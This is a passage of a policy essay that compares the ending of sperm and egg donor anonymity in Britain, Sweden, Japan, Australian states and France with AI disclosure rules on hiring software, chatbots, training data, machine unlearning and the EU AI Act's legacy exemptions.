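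Demand also grew. Births from donor sperm more than tripled between 2006 and 2019, from under 900 to over 2,800, mainly because more single women and female couples had treatment. A shortage in 2019 therefore doesn't show that fewer men were donating than in 2004. Donor counts also don't show that relying on imported sperm disadvantages the people conceived, because a donor's name and last known address are less useful to someone in Leeds if the address is in Ohio rather than Bradford.

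Sperm donors became older but less likely to have children, whereas many people had expected identifiable donors to be older men with families. The median age of sperm donors rose from 29 in the 1990s to 33 in the 2010s, and British donors were older, at 36. But the proportion who already had a child fell from 45% in 2005 to 18% in 2020, and among egg donors it fell from 54% to 31%. The HFEA suggests that clinics' recruitment campaigns, as well as the reform, may explain part of this change.

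### Sweden and Japan

Sweden has less data, with no national count from before 1985 to compare with later years. One clinic's figures from both periods, together with national figures for some of the years after the law, show that recruitment rose. In a 1991 article summarised in Eubios' *Abstracts on Sperm Donors 1991-1996*, a Swedish doctor still saw a shortage but thought hospitals could overcome it with more effort.

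Swedish clinics still had too few sperm donors in 2009. In *Swedish Sperm Donors Are Driven by Altruism*, Ekerhovd, Faurskov and Werner (2009) estimated that more than 250 Swedish recipients a year travelled to Denmark, where donors were then anonymous. Most of the 30 couples they interviewed were going abroad because of the shortage, which was particularly severe for couples who weren't white, and did not much mind whether the donor was anonymous.

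Donor numbers can fall without any reform, as they did in Japan. Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, which had offered anonymous sperm donation since 1949, stopped taking new patients in 2018 after losing donors. Hibino and Allan report that men became less willing to donate once they heard that children in other countries were increasingly gaining the right to know their biological parents. Donors' legal status was also unclear under Japanese law, so a donor might have feared that a child would claim an inheritance. Swedish and British donors had firmer legal protection. A government that ends anonymity should therefore settle donors' legal status first, or at least at the same time.

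A better test would compare Britain with a similar country that kept anonymity over the same years and used ICSI just as much. Without that comparison, we can conclude only that identity release probably made sperm more expensive and harder to get for some years, that small clinics suffered most, and that donation did not end.

### Whether parents tell their children

People can't use a right to ask for their donor's name if they don't know they had a donor. For a long time, nearly all donor-conceived people were in this position, including nearly all of those in the European study that the Victorian inquiry cited. Ravitsky, drawing on studies from the 2000s and earlier, still wrote in 2017 that most parents chose not to tell their children. They wanted to protect the child, hide the infertility, or protect the child's bond with the parent who had no genetic link.

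Recent Swedish figures are far better. Groundstroem, Paulin and colleagues (2026), in *Donor-conceived adolescents’ interest in obtaining information*, followed families who had started treatment between 2005 and 2008. Of the 165 families who took part when the children were teenagers, nine said they had not told the child about the donor, and another 22 had not explained the right to learn the donor's identity. So at least 19% of these children couldn't yet meaningfully use the right.

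The true share of children who didn't know about the donor may be higher, because parents who keep a secret have little reason to answer a survey about it. Researchers approached 216 families, and 51 did not take part. If none of those 51 had told their child, the share would rise from 5% to 28%. Many of the families also had two mothers, and their children would sooner or later have wondered about a father.

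Of the 96 teenagers whose answers the researchers analysed, 58% intended to ask for information about the donor, about a third were unsure and one in ten did not intend to. More of them wanted to know about the donor's background (78%) than the donor's identity (61%). Evidence on actual requests is sparse. *Psychosocial aspects of identity-release gamete donation* found only one study of them, from a single sperm bank. In American research that Groundstroem and colleagues review, about a third of eligible young adults had asked.

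A government could make sure donor-conceived people find out how they were conceived by marking their birth certificates. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks early telling is usually better for the child, but it opposes marking certificates because it wants parents to make the decision. Victoria has a gentler version. When a donor-conceived adult applies for a birth certificate, the registry attaches a separate page explaining that it holds more information. The certificate itself looks like anyone else's, so it doesn't reveal the donor conception to an employer. Parents have 18 years to tell the child themselves, but they can't keep the secret if the child applies for a new certificate as an adult.

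### Who does not know what about AI

AI can affect at least three groups of people without their knowledge. A job applicant may not know that software scored her application. Someone typing to a customer service agent or an online friend may not know that no human is replying. An illustrator may not know that a developer trained a model on her drawings.

| Who may not know | European Union | United States |
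|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | Data protection law requires notice of decisions made solely by software; the AI Act will extend this to software that assists with hiring decisions | Illinois has required notice since January 2026, and New York City since 2023 |
| Chatbot users | Since August 2026, developers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | New York requires companion apps to remind users every three hours; California requires notice if a reasonable person could be misled, and reminders for children |
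| People whose work trained a model | Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models must publish a summary of the training content | California has required a public summary of training data since January 2026 |

The rules that the Commission proposed to delay include the AI Act's hiring duty. Until that duty applies, an employer may argue that the existing law on automated decisions doesn't cover a hiring decision because a person made the final choice. The EU's highest court limited that argument in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

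### What happens when employers decide whether to tell

New York City has the longest compliance record, and it is discouraging. Its law tells employers to publish a bias audit of their hiring software and to notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers only software that substantially replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its software does.

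The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, probably because so few applicants get a notice.

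Employers that use AI in hiring are in much the same position as parents who don't want to tell their child about the donor. They may find disclosure awkward, and nobody else is likely to tell the applicant. British clinics at least had to report each treatment to the fertility regulator, the HFEA, whatever the parents decided. Similarly, the software supplier could give the regulator a list of its customers. An official could then apply for jobs at some of them and check whether they send a notice that AI is being used.

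The notice also has to be specific. "We may use AI in recruitment" will soon appear on every application form, and it tells applicants nothing about their own application. A rejection email could instead state whether software scored the application, whether a person read it, and how to ask for a review. A chain that already sends 12,000 such emails could add this at almost no cost. Like Victoria's extra page, the information would reach people who had never thought to ask for it.

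Compliance is easier to check for chatbots, because an inspector only has to open the app, but it may also matter less. Most people who use a companion app know it is a program and become attached to it anyway, so a reminder every three hours will probably do little for a lonely user. It should help more when a company gives its customer service software a human name and a photograph. Utah requires such a system to disclose that it is AI if the customer clearly asks. This right to ask works better here than in donor conception because customers can at least suspect the truth.

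Companies often warn that duties like these will drive products out of a market. The British experience suggests that this warning is overstated but should not be dismissed. Donors did not disappear, but small clinics that depended on larger ones struggled for a few years. A small employer may similarly depend on a supplier that won't explain how its software reaches a score, so the law should require suppliers to provide the information the employer needs for its notice.

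### One donor and billions of sources

The right-to-know argument applies quite well to job applicants. They care whether software rejected them, and their interest is neither trivial nor immoral, which is all that Groll's version requires. A supplier and an employer shouldn't be able to sign that interest away through a confidentiality clause, because the applicant never agreed to one. The interest is usually smaller than a person's interest in their origins, but knowing about the software lets an applicant challenge its decision.

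The argument applies poorly to training data. A sperm donor supplies half of a child's DNA, so learning his name answers the child's question. A model can have billions of sources, and a 100,000-word novel makes up one part in 100 million of a ten-trillion-word training set. No list of sources would explain the model to a user the way meeting a donor can explain a child's nose or musical talent.

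The people who most want to know are also different with AI. Novelists ask which models were trained on their books, while users rarely ask which novels went into a model. A novelist is therefore more like the donor than the child, except that the donor agreed to donate. An author's question is similar to one that British donors can ask the HFEA, which is how many children were born from their donations. But authors mostly want a say in whether developers use their work, and payment if they do. Those claims rest on consent and copyright, and would be just as strong if nobody cared about their own origins.

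Current disclosure rules don't answer the author's question very well. The EU's template asks developers to describe their main data sources and list the most heavily used websites, generally the top 10% by volume of text and other content, so an author whose stories are on a small site may not find that site listed. California requires only a high-level summary, but Elon Musk's company xAI still sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. The European Commission could not fine developers over their summaries until August 2026, so its enforcement record is still very short.

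In 2023 *The Atlantic* published a search tool for Books3, a collection of more than 180,000 pirated books that Meta and others had used to train models. Authors could enter their names to see which of their books were included. A law could require developers to offer the same service, so that authors could check for their own books without the developer publishing the whole list. This would be far easier for new models than for old ones, because developers can record the source of each text as they collect it.

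## Retrospective disclosure

The reforms that ended anonymity for new donors did not cover people conceived while donors were still promised anonymity. In Britain, for example, the HFEA can't name someone who donated before April 2005 unless they have chosen to give up their anonymity. In March 2017, Victoria became the first place in the world to override the promises made to earlier donors.

### Retrospective rules and new duties

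A retrospective rule changes the legal effect of something people did before the rule existed. A man who donated sperm in Melbourne in 1980 could expect the hospital to keep his name from any child, but Victoria's law ended that 37 years later.

A new duty on people who acted in the past resembles a retrospective rule, but it only changes what they must do from now on. Queensland, which has since copied Victoria, seeks records from doctors who stopped offering donor treatment long ago. According to the Queensland Government, its Act protects these doctors from civil and criminal liability for handing over donors' details, even if they promised the donors anonymity. The Act gives the doctors a new task without reopening whether the treatment was lawful, but it is retrospective for the donors in their records.

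Legislators can also make a law retrospective by accident. Queensland's Act required a phone number and email address for every donor, including those whose sperm was already in storage. In 2025 clinics told patients that they could no longer use some of the stored sperm, and Queensland had to amend the law after intense media coverage, as Page Provan recounts.

Enforcing an old law late is not retrospective. If the police charge someone in 2026 with a burglary from 2016, they are enforcing a law that already applied in 2016. Many complaints about how AI companies trained their models likewise allege breaches of laws that were already in force at the time.

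### Victoria's law of 2017

Before the reform, a donor-conceived person's rights in Victoria depended on the date of the donation:

| Date of donation | Access to the donor's name before 2015 | From 2015 | From March 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 1988 | No legal right | If the donor agreed | Yes |
| July 1988 to December 1997 | If the donor agreed | If the donor agreed | Yes |
| From January 1998 | Yes, as an adult | Yes, as an adult | Yes, as an adult |

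Supporters called the reform Narelle's Law, after Narelle Grech, a donor-conceived woman who had searched for her donor for 15 years. At 28 she learned that she had advanced bowel cancer, which was probably inherited, but she couldn't warn her eight half-siblings. She died in 2013, and Parliament passed the law on 23 February 2016, according to *Donor identification*, from the Australian Institute of Family Studies.

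VARTA, the state's specialist authority, handled the applications until it closed. When a donor-conceived person applied, VARTA traced the donor, told him about the application and offered him counselling. After four months it released his name, date of birth and donor code, whether or not he agreed.

The donor could refuse contact or, for example, allow it only by email. The applicant had to sign an undertaking to respect his choice, and breaking it carries a penalty. A refusal lasts five years, and the donor can renew it. He can also bar contact with his own children until they turn 18.

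A donor has a weaker right to information than a person conceived from his donation. He can apply for that person's name, but if the person is an adult, they must agree before he receives it.

### What past donors wanted

Only nine donors had given their views to the parliamentary inquiry that recommended the change, so the government paid for a wider consultation. Researchers from Monash University thought contacting donors through clinic files would itself invade their privacy, so they advertised in two newspapers, on the radio and on Facebook instead. Fifty-five people responded, and the researchers interviewed 42 of them. These 36 sperm donors and six egg donors had donated between 1970 and 1997.

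In VARTA's *Consultation with donors who donated gametes in Victoria, Australia before 1998* (2013), a little under half of the donors accepted that all donor-conceived people should be able to learn their donor's identity, and a little over half rejected this. One opponent called the proposal "a dreadful betrayal of an altruistic act". About half of the opponents suggested persuading donors instead, by having an intermediary write to each one to ask for permission.

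The researchers warned against treating this split as an estimate for donors in general. Of the 42 donors, 25 had already joined the state's Voluntary Register, which suggests that the group leaned towards openness. However, men who were furious about the proposal also had good reason to ring. Donors who had told nobody at home had the least reason to come forward, since they had the most to fear. Nine of the 42 said their families did not know, but the proportion among donors who never rang is unknown.

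### What happened after 2017

In its first two years under the law, VARTA received 163 applications about donations made before 1998. Donor-conceived people made 119 of them, donors 37 and parents seven. BioNews, the news site of the Progress Educational Trust, reported in 2019 that VARTA had located 29 donors, of whom 21 agreed to contact and eight refused.

That is an acceptance rate of 72%. Even if the 29 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 85%. The sample was not random, because 91 of the 163 applications were still open and VARTA had probably reached the donors who were easiest to find.

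The two sets of results are compatible, because a man can think the law is wrong and still agree to meet a particular person who has written him a friendly letter. The 21 acceptances are therefore weaker evidence for the law than they appear, since many of these donors might have agreed to a voluntary request from VARTA. But some may have agreed because they knew their names would be released anyway and preferred to manage the meeting themselves. The law's clearest effect was on the eight who refused, because the applicants could still learn their identities.

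Many of the people VARTA contacted after a donor applied did not know that they were donor-conceived, and they learned it from a government agency in their twenties, thirties or forties. About half chose to exchange information with the donor. The figures don't cover how the others reacted.

VARTA's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) records 97 applications to the Central Register in 2023–24, and between 67 and 113 in each of the six years before that. These totals cover all donors, so they don't show how the older ones fared. In June 2024, 95 contact preferences were in force, some from donor-conceived people. Over the previous year, people had lodged five, withdrawn five and extended 23. VARTA knew of no breach, though it would probably have heard of one only if somebody complained.

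These figures make it unlikely that the law caused a large number of unwanted visits. They are much weaker evidence about less visible harm, such as a donor's wife learning something he had kept from her for thirty years. They also end in June 2024, six months before VARTA closed.

### The dispute over broken promises

Guido Pennings, an ethicist at Ghent University, attacked the law in *Disrespectful and immoral retrospective legislation on donor anonymity* (BioNews). He argued that donors agreed to one arrangement and the state changed it without asking them, and that their consent is worth nothing if the terms can change afterwards. In his view, most would not have donated had they known, so the state has used them for other people's benefit. He added that parents also relied on the promise when they decided what to tell their children. Tony Bartone of the Australian Medical Association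 also feared that the law would weaken patients' confidence in informed consent (Symons, in *Donor anonymity legislation*).

Eric Blyth and Marilyn Crawshaw replied in *Retrospective removal of donor anonymity*, published in BioNews, that donors never really chose anonymity, because clinics presented it to them as a "fait accompli". This was probably true of many donors. One man in the 2013 consultation said he would have donated more often if he had thought he might meet his offspring. But people can rely on a term they didn't negotiate, as bank customers do. Another donor said he would never have donated without the guarantee of anonymity.

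A better reply is that the hospital had no right to promise donors secrecy. If someone buys a stolen bicycle from a dealer in good faith, the owner still gets it back, and the buyer's complaint is against the dealer. On this view, donors have a real grievance and are entitled to notice, support and perhaps compensation, but not to continued secrecy. The comparison works only if a donor-conceived person's claim to know who the donor is is about as strong as an owner's claim to a bicycle, and the two sides disagree about this.

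Supporters of the law also appeal to equal treatment. A person conceived from a donation made in December 1997 has the same interest in knowing who the donor was as a person conceived from one made in January 1998, and neither of these two people made any promise. Blyth and Crawshaw add that the state held the register, so it was the state that was withholding the information.

Taylor-Sands (2018), in *Removing Donor Anonymity*, answers that the two people's situations differ because their donors agreed to different things. She cites a Canadian appeal court's ruling that British Columbia could open birth records to adopted people without doing the same for donor-conceived people. The ruling means a government need not treat every group alike, but it doesn't make equal treatment a bad idea.

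Taylor-Sands mainly argues that a government may interfere with a donor's right to privacy for a good reason, but only as far as necessary. Victoria already had a milder law. Since 2015, people conceived before 1998 had been able to get the donor's name with his consent. That year's reforms also covered counselling, better information about siblings and the exchange of medical warnings that might save a life. The exchange of warnings dealt with much of what had troubled Grech. Taylor-Sands thinks the government should have stopped there. The evidence that anonymity harms people was thin, and in one Belgian study only a quarter of the children of lesbian mothers wanted to know the donor's identity. Disclosing a donor's name and date of birth also doesn't make him willing to have a relationship with the person conceived.

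This is the strongest case against the law. Its weakness is that a consent-based system gives the applicant no name when the donor refuses or never answers, and those are the cases in dispute. A name is useful even without contact, because it can lead to a photograph or an obituary. Symons (2017), in *The right to know versus the right to privacy*, accepts a strong presumption against retrospective laws but tentatively finds this one justified, because he considers identity so basic to a person's life. That seems about right, though a reader who gives genetic ties less weight could reasonably side with Taylor-Sands.

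Pennings also predicted that retrospective disclosure would damage trust. He argued that sensible men would stop donating because a government that can cancel anonymity might one day make donors pay maintenance. Victoria has not made donors pay maintenance. The number of clinic-recruited donors with sperm available in the state rose from 865 to 1,001 in the year to June 2024, so there is little sign that men are refusing to donate. But there is no comparable figure from before 2017, so the law may have put some men off.

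South Australia opened its old records in 2024, and Queensland's register began operating in March 2026. Western Australia has passed a similar law, but New South Wales still requires the consent of donors from before 2010. Czarnowski argues that Ontario should not copy Victoria, partly because the two have such different histories of overseeing donation. For Japan, Hibino and Allan recommend starting with future donors and a voluntary register for past ones, although Allan was a prominent supporter of Victoria's law.

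### Whether the contact veto is a fair compromise

With a right to refuse contact, the donor loses the anonymity he was promised but still controls whether the applicant may approach him. This preserves most of what he wanted if he mainly feared being approached by a stranger, but much less if he was ashamed of having donated and feared that someone would know.

Pennings called the procedure a "mockery" that burdens the donor with paperwork. Some donors in the consultation thought the veto was unfair to the people conceived. Others thought it was unenforceable, since an applicant can look up a donor's family and job online without contacting him. Taylor-Sands adds that threatening someone with a penalty for writing to a genetic parent is a poor start to any relationship.

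All of these criticisms have some merit, but the veto has worked better than its critics expected. Applicants seem to have complied with it, and fewer donors now ask for one when VARTA first contacts them. It may work partly because it is temporary. A donor who asks for a veto at 62 has to reconsider it at 67, when he may have retired, told his wife about the donation or become curious.

### DNA tests

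By 2017, hospitals could no longer guarantee the anonymity they had promised donors. Anyone can take an inexpensive test by posting a saliva sample to a company that compares their DNA with that of millions of other customers. Half-siblings share about 25% of their DNA, first cousins about 12.5% and second cousins about 3%. A donor-conceived person who matches an unknown second cousin can work out which great-grandparents they share, trace the descendants through public records, and look for a man of the right age who lived near the clinic.

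A donor can be identified through his relatives' DNA tests even if he never takes one himself. Suppose a donor-conceived person has 100 relatives on the donor's side who are second cousins or closer, and 5% of the population has tested. The chance that none of the 100 has tested is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If only 2% of the population has tested, the chance is still only 13%. These figures assume that relatives test independently and at the same rate as the population, but people often test together and some communities rarely test at all.

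*Donor conception, direct-to-consumer genetic testing, choices, and procedural justice* (2024), by Caroline Redhead and Lucy Frith, draws on interviews with donors, parents and donor-conceived people about consumer DNA tests. One man ordered a kit within a week of learning that he was donor-conceived. Others learned this from the test, with no counsellor to help them. People often reached a donor through someone else, such as his wife or child.

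Pennings also objects to people searching for a donor through a DNA database. He argues in BioEdge's *Is unmasking sperm donors immoral?* that they break the agreement with the donor just as a government would. But neither they nor a cousin who took a test out of interest in the family tree made that agreement, and it is hard to see what law could stop them.

Redhead and Frith argue that British law should give all donor-conceived people the same route to information, whenever the donation took place, and that any reform must seriously consider removing anonymity retrospectively, as Victoria did. They want a public review that weighs the interests of past donors, rather than immediate repeal. The HFEA's proposals appear to rule out retrospective removal.

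DNA tests strengthen the case for retrospective disclosure. They don't cancel a promise of anonymity just because they let people get round it, but they do mean that official disclosure can be the more private option for donors who are likely to be found anyway. A donor whom Victoria's officials traced got a letter, a counsellor, four months to prepare and an enforceable right to refuse contact. A British donor from 1995 may instead find that his daughter has received a Facebook message.

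### What AI developers did under earlier rules

A developer cannot undo the training of a model, just as a clinic cannot undo a conception. A government can still order the developer to disclose what it did, pay for it, or repair or withdraw the model, though only some of these orders would be retrospective.

Disclosure laws usually place a new duty on people or companies that acted before the law existed. California's training-data law, for example, covers generative AI systems released since January 2022, so a developer must now describe data that it may have collected five years ago. The law doesn't make collecting that data unlawful, so the developer's position is closer to the Queensland doctor's than to the donor's. In the European Union, developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish summaries of their training data, and may explain gaps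 where the information no longer exists.

The largest payment so far also came under existing law. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. A judge had ruled in June 2025 that training on books could be fair use, the American exception to copyright, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Copying pirated books was already risky when Anthropic did it, and nobody had promised the company that it was safe. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but did not require it to destroy its models.

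Much of the law on AI training was unsettled when developers trained their models, and courts are now deciding whether that training was lawful. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026 and that an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a legal search company, that September. ROSS had trained its tool on a competitor's case summaries, and the court held that this was not fair use. A developer who loses such a case may feel that the rules changed afterwards, but its claim to protection is weaker than that of the donor, who relied on an explicit promise, because the developer took a risk on an open question.

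American regulators have also ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. The company had to delete the pictures and the models it had built with them. In 2022 the FTC required the same of WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The FTC relied on existing law in both cases.

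Deletion is a sensible penalty for a small model with one owner, because the company would otherwise keep the benefit of the data. Deleting a general-purpose model, like suspending a licence, would hurt every business that has built on the model. A court could instead set the developer a deadline for replacing the model with one trained without the data, and charge the developer for every month until then.

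### Why removing data is so difficult

People often imagine that a developer could simply take one book out of a model. A model doesn't keep its training texts in separate files. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them in small steps. In simplified form, each step is

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

where the gradient is calculated from a batch of text and indicates how to change each weight so that the model predicts that text better. Every gradient depends on the weights at that moment, and those depend on everything the model has already seen. If a novel came up in step 1,000, it slightly altered step 1,001 and all the steps after it. Subtracting the novel's own adjustment at the end would leave those later effects in place.

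The only sure way to remove a book from a model is to retrain the model without it, which for a leading model takes months and a great deal of money. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a cheaper method. The developer divides the data into, say, twenty parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a book, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, at about a twentieth of the cost. But this has to be planned before training starts, so it doesn't help with existing models. Large language models built this way would also lose much of their ability, because each component model would learn from only a twentieth of the text.

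Developers can also train an existing model further so that it stops producing the unwanted material, but this tends to hide knowledge more than remove it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested methods meant to preserve a model's other abilities. The models kept about 21% of what they were supposed to have forgotten, and 83% after the researchers compressed them, which is a routine way to make models cheaper to run.

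Legislators should therefore be wary of giving people a right to have their data removed from existing models. Developers could nominally comply by adding a filter that blocks certain answers. That may be enough for an author who mainly wants to stop a chatbot from reciting her novel, but not for one who objects to the model having been trained on it at all.

### Which past AI practices are like anonymous donation

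Victoria's reform was defensible largely because it was limited. It opened records to people who had never agreed to the secrecy and often had no other official way to get the information. It did not punish donors for donating, make them legal fathers or require them to pay anything. It gave them warning, counselling and a way to limit contact. A law without these features would need a much stronger justification.

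| Feature of Victoria's reform | Rejected job applicants | Authors whose books trained a model | Companion chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person asking never agreed to the secrecy | Yes | Yes | Users often want the secrecy kept |
| Records may still exist | For a few months or years | Often, if the developer kept its files | Yes, in users' accounts |
| Disclosure brings no penalty | Only if the law limits its use | No, it may lead to a lawsuit | The harm would fall on users |

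Past job applicants have the best claim to retrospective disclosure. A new law could let anyone rejected since 2024 ask whether software scored their application. Unlike a donor, an employer has no private life to protect. The law could give employers four months to prepare, as Victoria gave donors. As a simple remedy, it could also let applicants have a person reread their application if the job or a similar one is still open. Fining employers for not giving a notice that no law required at the time would be much harder to defend.

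Authors are like the applicants in one respect, since they made no agreement with the developer. But a list of the books in a training set would also show who might have a claim against the developer. At $3,000 a book, admitting to 100,000 pirated titles could cost $300 million, so developers will resist full disclosure far more strongly than most donors did. Following Queensland's protection for doctors, a legislature could protect developers from claims that publishing the list broke a confidentiality agreement, while still allowing authors to sue over the copying. Developers could then no longer use those agreements as an excuse for secrecy, but they would still have their main reason for it, which is the risk of being sued by authors.

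Users of companion chatbots are in the same position as the donors. They confided in a program on the understanding that their conversations would stay private, and a law meant to protect them would break that promise if it opened old conversations to researchers or the police. Companies can also break it by changing their terms to allow training on conversations they already hold. The FTC warned in 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to cover old data could be unfair or deceptive. A company that wants to use old conversations should have to ask each user first and treat silence as a refusal.

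## Exemptions and deadlines for what already exists

When Britain ended donor anonymity in April 2005, its clinics still had frozen sperm from men who had been promised anonymity. The government gave clinics a year to use it, rather than making them discard it immediately or letting them use it until it ran out. This was a legacy exemption, which lets existing stock or systems continue under the old rules, either temporarily or permanently.

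Legacy exemptions take four forms, and the British reform contained all of them:

- A permanent exemption has no end date. People who donated before April 2005 stay anonymous for life unless they choose otherwise.
- A time-limited exemption ends on a set date. Clinics could use anonymous donors' sperm and eggs until 31 March 2006.
- Some exemptions end when something significant changes. The British one covered donors who had "last registered" before April 2005, so a donor who registered again under the new rules lost it.
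- Some cover only people who already rely on the old arrangement. After March 2006, parents could still use an anonymous donor to give their child a full sibling.

### Britain's extra year

The HFEA enforced the deadline through clinics' licences. In June 2005 it told clinics in a letter, *Transitional period for use of gametes from anonymous donors* (2005), that it would add a condition to every licence banning the use of anonymous donors' sperm and eggs once the year was over, with a few exceptions. Until then, clinics could use such sperm and eggs only if they had collected them before April 2005.

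A second letter a month later, HFEA (2005), corrected this mistake and explained that the Department of Health had miscommunicated its policy. Clinics could use anything from a donor who had registered before April 2005, even if he gave the sample afterwards. The exemption therefore applied to the donor rather than the sample, so a man who registered in March 2005 could keep supplying new anonymous sperm for another year.

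Only 28% of people conceived from donations in 2005 can learn their donor's name, according to the HFEA's *Donors urged to update their contact details*. About a quarter of all those conceived that year were presumably conceived before the reform began in April. Even if everyone in the 28% was conceived after that, only about 37% of those conceived in the reform's first nine months gained the right it was meant to create. The extra year benefited clinics and patients but harmed people who did not yet exist.

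The HFEA lists two exceptions that lasted beyond the year, one for siblings and one that let patients use embryos they had already created with an anonymous donor. Both are easier to defend than the general extension. A younger child conceived under the sibling exception has no right to the donor's name, but neither does the older child, who has the same genetic parents.

### France runs down its old stock

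France allowed more time. A 2021 law ended anonymity for new donors from September 2022, and an August 2023 decree let clinics use sperm and eggs from earlier, anonymous donors until 31 March 2025. Officials wanted the earliest date that would not cause a shortage, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Don de gamètes*.

At the end of 2022, French clinics had more than 100,000 straws (thin tubes of frozen sperm) from anonymous donors. *Fin des gamètes anonymes* (2025), from the Agence de la biomédecine, the national agency that oversees donation, reports that fewer than 30,000 were left at the deadline. Most of these were unusable anyway, because the donor had reached the French limit of ten births or the quality was too low. Meanwhile, 2,177 new donors had supplied over 100,000 straws, enough for about two years. Clinics with plenty of old sperm also pooled more than 10,000 straws, which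 13 centres drew on in 2024. This had led to over 200 pregnancies by the end of that year.

The deadline does not seem to have made patients wait longer. The average wait for treatment with donor sperm rose from 15.5 months in 2023 to 17.7 in 2024, while clinics could still use the old stock, and stayed at 17.7 in 2025. The waiting list grew from about 7,600 people to 10,600 during 2024 and fell to 8,700 by the end of 2025, according to the Agence de la biomédecine. Clinics also held 11% fewer first consultations in 2025, so the list may have shrunk partly because fewer people joined it. Most of the pressure came from demand, since the 2021 law had also opened treatment to single women and female couples. Average waits ranged from 8 months at some centres to 28 at others.

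The decree also covered embryos, so clinics would have had to destroy thousands that patients were still hoping to use. Patients' groups and doctors protested, and on 6 March 2025, less than four weeks before the deadline, the health ministry exempted existing embryos. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Clap de fin pour les FIV avec dons anonymes* (2025) reports that before using these embryos, patients must sign a document acknowledging that the child may not be able to learn who the donor was.

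The parents are informed when they sign, but their child may go without information about the donor. A French commission contacts past donors on behalf of people who ask for this information. By January 2025 it had sent 512 replies, of which 73 contained information about the donor. Those were mostly old cases, with applicants in their thirties on average, so people born from recent embryos may be more likely to get information.

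### Queensland's unverifiable samples

In July 2024, the BBC's *Australian state orders sperm bank purge over mix-ups* and other reports gave the impression that Queensland had ordered clinics to destroy large amounts of frozen sperm. The state's Office of the Health Ombudsman corrected this within days. According to its *Health Ombudsman investigation report into health services delivered by assisted reproductive technology* (2024), the office had made no such order and had no power to make one.

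The Office of the Health Ombudsman's *Investigation of ART providers in QLD* describes an audit at one provider that rated thousands of samples frozen before 2020 as high risk. The provider could not show that two people had witnessed each step between the donor and the frozen vial, so a vial might contain another man's sperm. The industry's accreditation committee proposed disposing of all donor material that failed current identification standards, and the ombudsman recommended that the committee require every clinic to do so.

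A longer deadline would not have helped, because nobody can now witness something that happened in a laboratory in 2015. Refusing an exemption is reasonable when the fault can't be repaired and could give a child the wrong genetic father. The committee warned that some parents would lose the chance to give their child a sibling from the same donor. Clinics might save a few batches by comparing the DNA in one vial with that of the donor or of a child already born from the batch, though another vial in the batch could still be mislabelled.

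A missing email address is a much smaller fault, but Queensland's 2024 Act at first barred clinics from using stored sperm for that reason too. The amended rules, which took effect in March 2026, depend on how far each patient had got by 19 September 2024. The Queensland Parliament's *Health Legislation Amendment Act (No. 3) 2025* (2025) distinguishes these cases:

| Situation before 19 September 2024 | What the clinic may do now |
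|---|---|
| A patient had become pregnant with sperm or eggs that a clinic had allocated to her | Use the rest for her, despite missing details, the ten-family limit and the 15-year limit on use |
| A clinic had allocated a donated embryo to a patient | Use it for her on the same terms |
| An embryo existed, but no clinic had allocated it to a patient as a donated embryo | Apply to the health department for approval |
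| Sperm or eggs were in storage, with no such patient | Collect the missing details first, or apply for approval |

None of this overrides a donor's withdrawal of consent. In other hard cases, the department can approve a treatment after considering whether a refusal would be "unfairly harsh". A clinic that disagrees with a refusal can ask the department to reconsider but can't take the case to the state tribunal.

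Even an exemption for people midway through treatment can miss some of them. The first version of Queensland's law protected the "person" who had been pregnant. The Queensland Government's *Health Legislation Amendment Bill (No. 3) 2025 Explanatory Notes* (2025) notes that this excluded female couples in which one partner had carried the first child and the other wanted to carry the second. The amended version covers the patient's partner at the time and any surrogate. According to Page Provan's *Queensland’s IVF Legislation Crisis Explained*, practitioners had only 13 days to comment on the original proposals, which may be why nobody caught the problem sooner.

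### What the EU AI Act exempts

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act covers AI that was on the market before the rules applied. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the dates in July 2026, so many older summaries are now wrong. The table follows the amended text, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces.

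| Type of AI | Exempt if on the market before | When it must comply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in fields such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | By 2 August 2030 in any case |
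| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video, which must mark their output as artificial | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |

The Act's outright bans apply to old and new systems alike.

The amendment delayed the rules for hiring software by 16 months and moved the cut-off for the exemption by the same amount, so systems that reach the market during those months will also be exempt, some of them indefinitely. A council that uses an exempt system to choose staff must make it comply by August 2030, but a supermarket need not do so until the system's design changes.

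The exemption also lets a supplier that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline keep selling the same type and model to new customers, as long as the design doesn't change. Britain's exemption likewise covered new samples from an existing donor, but only for a year. The original Act's stated reasons for sparing existing systems included the need to ensure "continuity of the use of AI systems", according to SpringLex. Continuity is a good reason to protect an employer that already depends on the software, but it doesn't explain why another employer should be able to buy the same software for the first time in 2031.

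Article 111 protects the product, regardless of who buys it. It has no equivalent of the sibling exemption that would cover only people who already rely on a system.

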